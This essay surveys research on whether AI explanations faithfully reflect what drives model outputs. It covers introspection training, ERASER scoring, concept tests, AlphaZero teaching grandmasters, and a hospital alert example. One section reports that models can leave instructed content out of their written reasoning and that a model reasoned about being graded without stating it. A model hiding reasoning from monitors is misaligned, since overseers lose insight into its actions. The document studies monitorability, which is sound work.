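Developers can find out what influences a model's answers by changing its inputs, then train the model to report those influences accurately. But this training also changes the model's behaviour, so the model may learn to describe how it behaved before.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a way around this in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained models to say whether their answer would change if a particular cue were absent, taking the correct responses from the models' behaviour before training. They also penalised the models for departing from that behaviour. The behaviour still shifted a little, and the explanations shifted with it. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time for exam questions with hints, 82% for judging who was at fault in personal stories, and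 63% for deciding whether to refuse a request.

Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues think the training examples have to stay roughly true of the model as it changes. When they altered activations directly, the alterations that changed an answer usually changed the explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.53 without it. This is good evidence that the explanations had come to depend on some of the same activations as the answers.

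A model that can identify an influence on its answer may still not mention it in an ordinary explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the researchers add the word "secretly" to the question, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy.

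Cheah and colleagues first trained two models on examples to predict whether an inserted phrase would change their answer. The models became good at this, but still seldom mentioned the phrase when explaining their answers. The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, rewarding an explanation if it mentioned a phrase that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't. They measured success by the correlation between whether a phrase changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, so a model that mentioned every phrase would score zero. Scores rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on questions unlike those used in training.

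Training for faithful explanations therefore works when developers know which influences to test. It is much less clear whether it teaches models to disclose other influences. In Cheah and colleagues' experiments, training with randomly inserted phrases made one of the two models slightly more likely to disclose the influence of a user's opinion. It had no such effect on the other model, and training on users' opinions didn't make either model more likely to disclose the influence of random phrases. A lender could probably train a model to report when an applicant's district affected a decision, but this might not make it disclose an influence that nobody had thought of.

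### How much of the thinking is still in the text?

A chain of thought has an advantage over an explanation given afterwards. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing down intermediate steps, the text has to contain some of the real work. For the same reason, a person who multiplies two large numbers on paper leaves a useful record, even if they would describe their method badly the next day.

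Fewer problems now force a model to write out its working. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six.

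By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned about being graded without writing this down. The reasoning it did write was denser and harder to interpret than that of previous models.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. When AISI told models to leave out particular content, recent ones did so more successfully than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the models were following explicit instructions, and that AISI gives no figures for how often they omit things in ordinary use.

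This loss matters most for long and difficult tasks, such as those in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, where investigators relied heavily on chains of thought. A loan decision based on a few facts is so easy that earlier models could probably have made it without writing anything. The reasoning a model writes about such a decision may be accurate, but the decision was never hard enough to guarantee that.

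Written reasoning is still worth reading, because in Young's tests it acknowledged about 70% of the cues that had changed an answer. A reviewer who finds a clear statement that an applicant's district counted against them has a strong reason to investigate. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the district played no part, so the reviewer would still need to rerun the application with a different district.

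## Must a model's explanation resemble the reasons a person would give?

Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 sounded like a person's, but it described the method children learn at school instead of the one Claude had used. An accurate explanation would have sounded stranger. This is one reason to think that a model's explanation need not resemble the reasons a person would give. The full argument runs like this:

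1. An explanation is good if it serves its purpose.
2. People are often wrong about their own reasons, so their self-reports are no standard of faithfulness.
3. Researchers can copy a model, rerun it and alter its activations in ways they can't with a brain. They can therefore test an explanation without comparing it to a person's.
4. A model may compute its answer in a way no person does, and a faithful explanation of it will then sound unfamiliar.
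5. So people should judge a model's explanation by whether it is faithful and useful, not by whether it sounds human.

The conclusion is largely right, but some purposes do require an explanation in familiar terms.

### An explanation for whom?

A car might be red because it reflects light of a certain wavelength, because its owner likes red, or because the dealer had no other colour. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) point out that all of these can be true, but which one explains the colour depends on who is asking. The wavelength suits a physics lesson, and the owner's taste suits a chat about a friend's new car. They say an explanation must be relevant to the purpose of the question, let the hearer act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. Telling a loan applicant that the algorithm's output was "no" fails because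 it gives the applicant nothing to act on.

An explanation must be approximately true, because a soothing but false letter might serve a lender that wants to avoid complaints. The first premise therefore holds only if the purpose is that of the person asking, and if only a faithful explanation counts as serving it. Requiring strict accuracy would be too demanding, though. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* notes that idealized scientific models misrepresent what they describe and still provide genuine understanding. A simplified explanation is acceptable if the details it leaves out wouldn't change what the person asking should do.

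### Why human reasons are a poor benchmark

The second premise is true of some decisions, such as choosing between identical stockings, but people described quite accurately how they weighed the features of rental homes. The argument barely needs this premise, because even a radiologist with perfect self-knowledge could explain only how they had read a scan, which is no evidence of how a model read it. In Communications of the ACM's *AI, Explain Yourself*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a similar point. People who recognise a cat may mention its pointy ears and tail afterwards, but Davis thinks that explaining the recognition is a different task from recognising the cat.

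On the third premise, Sarkar (2022) agrees in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that people can't sample the activity of their own neurons, while anyone with access to a model can in theory reproduce a decision and inspect it in any detail. But Sarkar doubts that this access helps much. Physicists know the equations that govern three bodies moving under gravity, yet have no general formula for where the bodies will go. Similarly, activations have to be summarised before they explain anything. People can take in only so much, so summaries of larger models must leave out more.

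This is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation, but researchers can test a single claim without one. They replaced Texas with California in Claude's network and saw the answer change, and they didn't need to understand the rest of the network to do it.

Such tests are harder to interpret when they alter a language model's input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and that removing a comma can change the output. A model may also still predict whether a review is positive after researchers delete every word that expresses an opinion. The explanation that cited those words may have been unfaithful, or the model may have used other knowledge once they were gone. Researchers need repeated runs and comparisons with irrelevant edits to tell the difference.

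Besides Claude's addition, chess offers some evidence for the fourth premise. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They trained classifiers to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its activations. In early layers, the most accurate classifiers were right about 80% to 85% of the time. By the fifteenth of 18 layers, accuracy was typically 50% to 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

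Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers work in an "alien" way, but the network may have used the human concepts early on and kept only what it needed to choose a move. The addition example is stronger evidence of an unfamiliar method, because researchers traced the steps that led to the answer. Models don't always work in unfamiliar ways, though. Many people would also go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, so researchers have to find out in each case how familiar a model's method is.

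### Scoring explanations against human highlights

Researchers who expect explanations to look human can reward the wrong ones. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven collections of texts in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. Researchers can score an explanation by how much the words it highlights overlap with the words people marked. One measure divides the number of words in both selections by the number in either. If a person marks five words and an explanation highlights five, and four are the same, the overlap is 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. Anything above 0.5 counts as a match.

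DeYoung and colleagues say plainly that overlap measures plausibility and doesn't establish what a model relied on. They therefore added two tests of faithfulness. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive:

- **Comprehensiveness** is how far its confidence falls when researchers delete the highlighted words. If it falls to 50%, the score is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. A high score suggests that the words mattered.
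- **Sufficiency** is how far its confidence falls when researchers keep only the highlighted words. If it falls to 85%, the score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A low score suggests that the words were enough.

The table shows results for one model of film reviews. The attention method ranks words by the weights the network computes when it combines them, and the gradient method ranks them by how sensitive the output is to each one. People also marked words in the reviews, and the overlap score here is higher when a method ranks the marked words above the others.

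| Method | Overlap with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention scored best on overlap and LIME scored hardly better than chance, yet the words LIME picked out mattered most to the model. The two standards don't always conflict, since LIME did best on both overlap and comprehensiveness in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. But someone who had only the overlap scores couldn't tell whether the two standards agreed.

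The words people mark often don't show how they reached their own answers. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that, for one of the collections, people saw the correct answer and highlighted words that justified it, which may differ from how they would have reached it themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that people can have different good reasons for the same judgment, such as whether a post is hate speech, so a single set of marks is too narrow a standard even for plausibility.

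Overlap with the evidence people would mark is most misleading when a model has gone wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that an explanation method should work for incorrect predictions as well as correct ones. A person asked to mark the evidence for "horse" in a photograph would mark the horse, so the heatmaps that exposed the horse detector's reliance on a copyright tag would have scored badly on overlap.

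But judging explanations by faithfulness instead of overlap doesn't produce a single ranking. In the table, the gradient method beats attention on comprehensiveness but loses to it on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals are possible in general. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete standard until someone decides what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons would test that claim, and how to combine the results. These choices have to be justified by the explanation's purpose, so judging whether an explanation is faithful already involves asking what it is for.

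### How people ask why

The computer scientist Tim Miller thinks that researchers who design explanations should learn from how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller reviews work from the social sciences and draws four main lessons:

- People ask why one thing happened instead of another, though they often leave the alternative unstated.
- They expect one or two causes, which the explainer selects, with some bias, from a great many.
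- They find causes more helpful than probabilities.
- They treat explaining as a social exchange, in which the explainer takes account of what the listener already believes.

An explanation can follow these lessons and still be faithful to an unfamiliar process, because the lessons concern the explanation's form. Suppose someone asks why Claude answered 95 instead of 92. A good reply is that one path put the sum near 92 and another determined that it had to end in 5. This reply is short, causal and aimed at the question, even though few people would say they add that way. A contrastive question can also be easier to answer because, as *Explainable AI* (2017) notes, the explainer needs to understand only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event.

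People's habit of selecting causes is more worrying, because it helps explain why a lender's letter that left out the district penalty would probably satisfy an applicant. Miller's findings show which explanations people accept. That is useful for presenting an explanation, but it doesn't prevent a misleading choice of causes, so somebody still has to check what the explanation leaves out.

### Beliefs and reasons

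Zerilli, one of the philosophers behind the double standard argument, gives human-style explanations a bigger role. Many methods for explaining AI give up completeness, and even realism, to be understandable. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli (2020) thinks this approach is broadly right, because to assess whether a decision is justified, people often need only an explanation that is structured somewhat like beliefs and desires and lets them track the system's behaviour.

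The pneumonia models show why explaining a model in terms of beliefs is attractive. A doctor might hear that a neural network rated a patient as low-risk because it "believed" that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. Even if the network contained nothing like a belief, the doctor could predict that it would underestimate the risk to other patients with asthma, and would know that the supposed belief was a dangerous basis for sending someone home. A list of activations would be far less useful.

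The most important requirement is that an explanation track the model's behaviour, because anyone can invent a belief that fits a single decision. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a text generated from a model's activations that describes the model as deciding to soften bad news. This description is highly plausible but could be unfaithful. If it is right, altering the relevant activations should make the model blunter. Mayne and colleagues applied much the same standard to models' self-explanations. These helped with prediction but left most errors uncorrected, so an explanation that mentions reasons does not necessarily track behaviour well.

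Zerilli claims only that such explanations are often sufficient, and accepts that some situations call for deeper ones. A developer who wants to correct the pneumonia network needs a deeper one, because knowing about the "belief" doesn't reveal what else the network learned. This view is therefore closer to the original argument than it seems. Zerilli recommends a human form for many explanations, but tests them against the model's behaviour rather than against what a person would have said.

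### Testing for concepts doctors use

Been Kim, a researcher at Google, developed a method that starts from human concepts and tests whether a model uses them. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Kim describes how a doctor could apply it to a model that diagnoses cancer from images of cells. Doctors look for fused glands in such images, so the doctor collects about 20 examples of them. The method finds the pattern these examples produce in the model's activations and scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly that pattern pushes the model towards a diagnosis of cancer. If a random pattern has the same effect, the researchers reject the result.

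A high score for fused glands would reassure the doctor that the model uses relevant evidence. If doctors notice that the model diagnoses cancer in many bluish images, they can also test the concept "blue". A high score would mean that the model relies on a flaw in the images. Kim says the aim is to find out when a system is unsafe, not to create trust, because people are easy to persuade.

This shows that an explanation can use a doctor's own vocabulary while the model's activations determine the answer to the doctor's question. Kim recalls a specialist in diabetic eye disease who was excited by the method because she already had many hypotheses about what a model might be doing.

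The method can't test a concept that nobody thinks of, or one that examples can't express. Kim mentions how hard it would be to collect images of "love". A model might score highly for fused glands and rely just as much on something no doctor has listed. That could be a fault like the blue tint, or a real sign of cancer that doctors haven't discovered. A low score for every familiar concept would be a reason to investigate a model, but it wouldn't prove that the model was wrong.

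### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

If a model uses ideas that people lack, people may be able to learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn such ideas from AlphaZero, a system that taught itself chess and plays better than any human.

The researchers first compared the line of play AlphaZero selected in a position with worse lines it had searched. They looked for patterns in its activations that were consistently stronger along the selected line, and treated each one as a possible concept. Most were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

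To check that a concept was teachable, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. To check that a concept was new, they measured whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

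Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
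| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square straight away. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. Later in its plan, it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade chess players normally avoid, which works only because of that weakness. The grandmaster said a key idea in another puzzle based on the same concept was "not natural".

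Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it is too small to show more than that. They had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to look for odd moves in general. Some may also have come from easier puzzles in the final round, though the researchers assigned puzzles to rounds at random.

Even so, the results are a good reason not to reject an explanation just because its ideas are unfamiliar. They also show that putting a model's ideas into words can lose part of them. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing ideas, because words are tied to those ideas. They avoided this problem by teaching the concepts through examples, without naming them. The grandmasters could therefore have gained tacit knowledge, like that of nurses who recognise a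 sick baby before they can say how. This approach suits experts with time to practise, but a refused loan applicant can't be expected to study dozens of examples to find out why.

### When people are owed a justification

Sarkar imagines a mother who asks her son why he ate his brother's dessert. "Because I was hungry" may be the true cause, but she is asking him to justify taking something that wasn't his. "Because he stole a sausage from me first" at least offers a justification. People who ask why a model refused them a loan or put them at the back of a queue are often asking for a justification too, and even a faithful description of the causal mechanism doesn't provide one.

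*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a correct description of a model doesn't justify a claim about how the world works, even with proof that the model predicts well. The pneumonia models, for example, did treat asthma as a sign of low risk and predicted hospital deaths well, but asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia.

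A justification has to resemble the reasons a person would give, because it appeals to facts and rules that other people can dispute. This is the main limit on the original argument, whose conclusion holds for explanations of what a model did. The organisation that uses the model should provide the justification, but shouldn't present it as a description of the model's calculation.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) propose that explanations should have both "model-fit", so that people can understand and check how the system decided, and "world-fit", so that they can connect the decision to evidence they can assess. They interviewed ten people about how they spot fake online reviews and used the answers to guide explanations written by a language model. In a second study, 166 people preferred these explanations to highlighted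 words on all six measures, including trust and ease of understanding.

The study measured only what people thought of the explanations, not whether they became better at spotting fake reviews. It is therefore better evidence that people like world-fit than that an explanation can have both kinds of fit. The researchers recognise the danger of fluent but unfounded stories and recommend testing both kinds. Sometimes no honest explanation will have both. If a classifier flags a review because of a quirk of punctuation, an explanation that mentions the review's lack of personal detail will suit the reader but misdescribe the classifier. The mismatch is then worth reporting, because it means the classifier used grounds people might not accept.

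Herrewijnen and colleagues would also judge explanations by what people can do with them. They say this usefulness complements faithfulness but can't replace it, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Yet they suggest treating a language model's explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate, whether or not it reveals how the model reached its answer. These positions are hard to reconcile fully, since a doctor who has checked an argument can safely act on it even if the model never used it.

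### An infection alert

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to estimate each patient's risk of a serious infection every hour, and alerts a nurse when the estimate reaches 20%. One night it gives a patient recovering from surgery a risk of 26%. The patient's heart rate and temperature have risen since yesterday, and a doctor has just ordered a blood culture, which is a test for bacteria in the blood. The hospital's software reruns the network with one fact changed at a time:

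| Patient's record | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| As it was at the time of the alert | 26% |
| With yesterday's heart rate | 23% |
| With yesterday's temperature | 22% |
| Without the order for a blood culture | 11% |

Experienced nurses asked to mark the evidence of infection would probably mark the heart rate and temperature. An explanation that cited only these would match their marks well, but changing either reading would not have prevented the model's alert, while removing the doctor's order would have.

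The nurse has to decide what to do in the next few minutes, and needs to know why the alert came now and not an hour ago, but doesn't need to know about the network's activations. A useful message would identify the new order for a blood culture as the trigger, and list the changes in heart rate and temperature for the nurse to check at the bedside. The nurse would then realise that the alert largely reflected the doctor's suspicion of infection. If the message mentioned only the heart rate and temperature, the nurse might mistake the alert for an independent second opinion and become too sure that the patient had an infection.

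The developer needs to know whether the network's alerts generally depend on the orders. One patient's record can't show that, so the developer should remove the orders from thousands of past records and count how many alerts disappear. If most do, the network is of little use for catching infections that doctors haven't yet suspected, which is its main purpose. Retraining it without the orders might not be enough, because it could infer a doctor's suspicion from other entries, such as an extra visit at night. The developer may have to examine the network's activations for signs of this, and can use an explanation that would mean nothing to the nurse.

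**The complaints panel** hears about another patient with the same readings, whose doctor had not ordered a blood culture. The network estimated the risk at 11% and sent no alert, and by morning the patient was seriously ill. The panel first needs a reliable record of what the network received, what it displayed and what the staff did. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist interviewed by Communications of the ACM, compares such records to the flight recorders investigators use after a plane crash. The panel can then have someone add a blood culture order to the recorded input and rerun the network. If the estimate rises to 26%, the missing order explains the missing alert.

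That still doesn't settle whether the hospital treated the patient properly. The panel has to ask why the hospital chose a system that tends not to send an alert until a doctor is already worried, how it tested the system, and whether it warned staff not to be reassured by the absence of an alert. The hospital's managers must answer with reasons the patient's family can understand and challenge. If the managers knew about the problem and did nothing, an accurate explanation of the missing alert will help the family's case.
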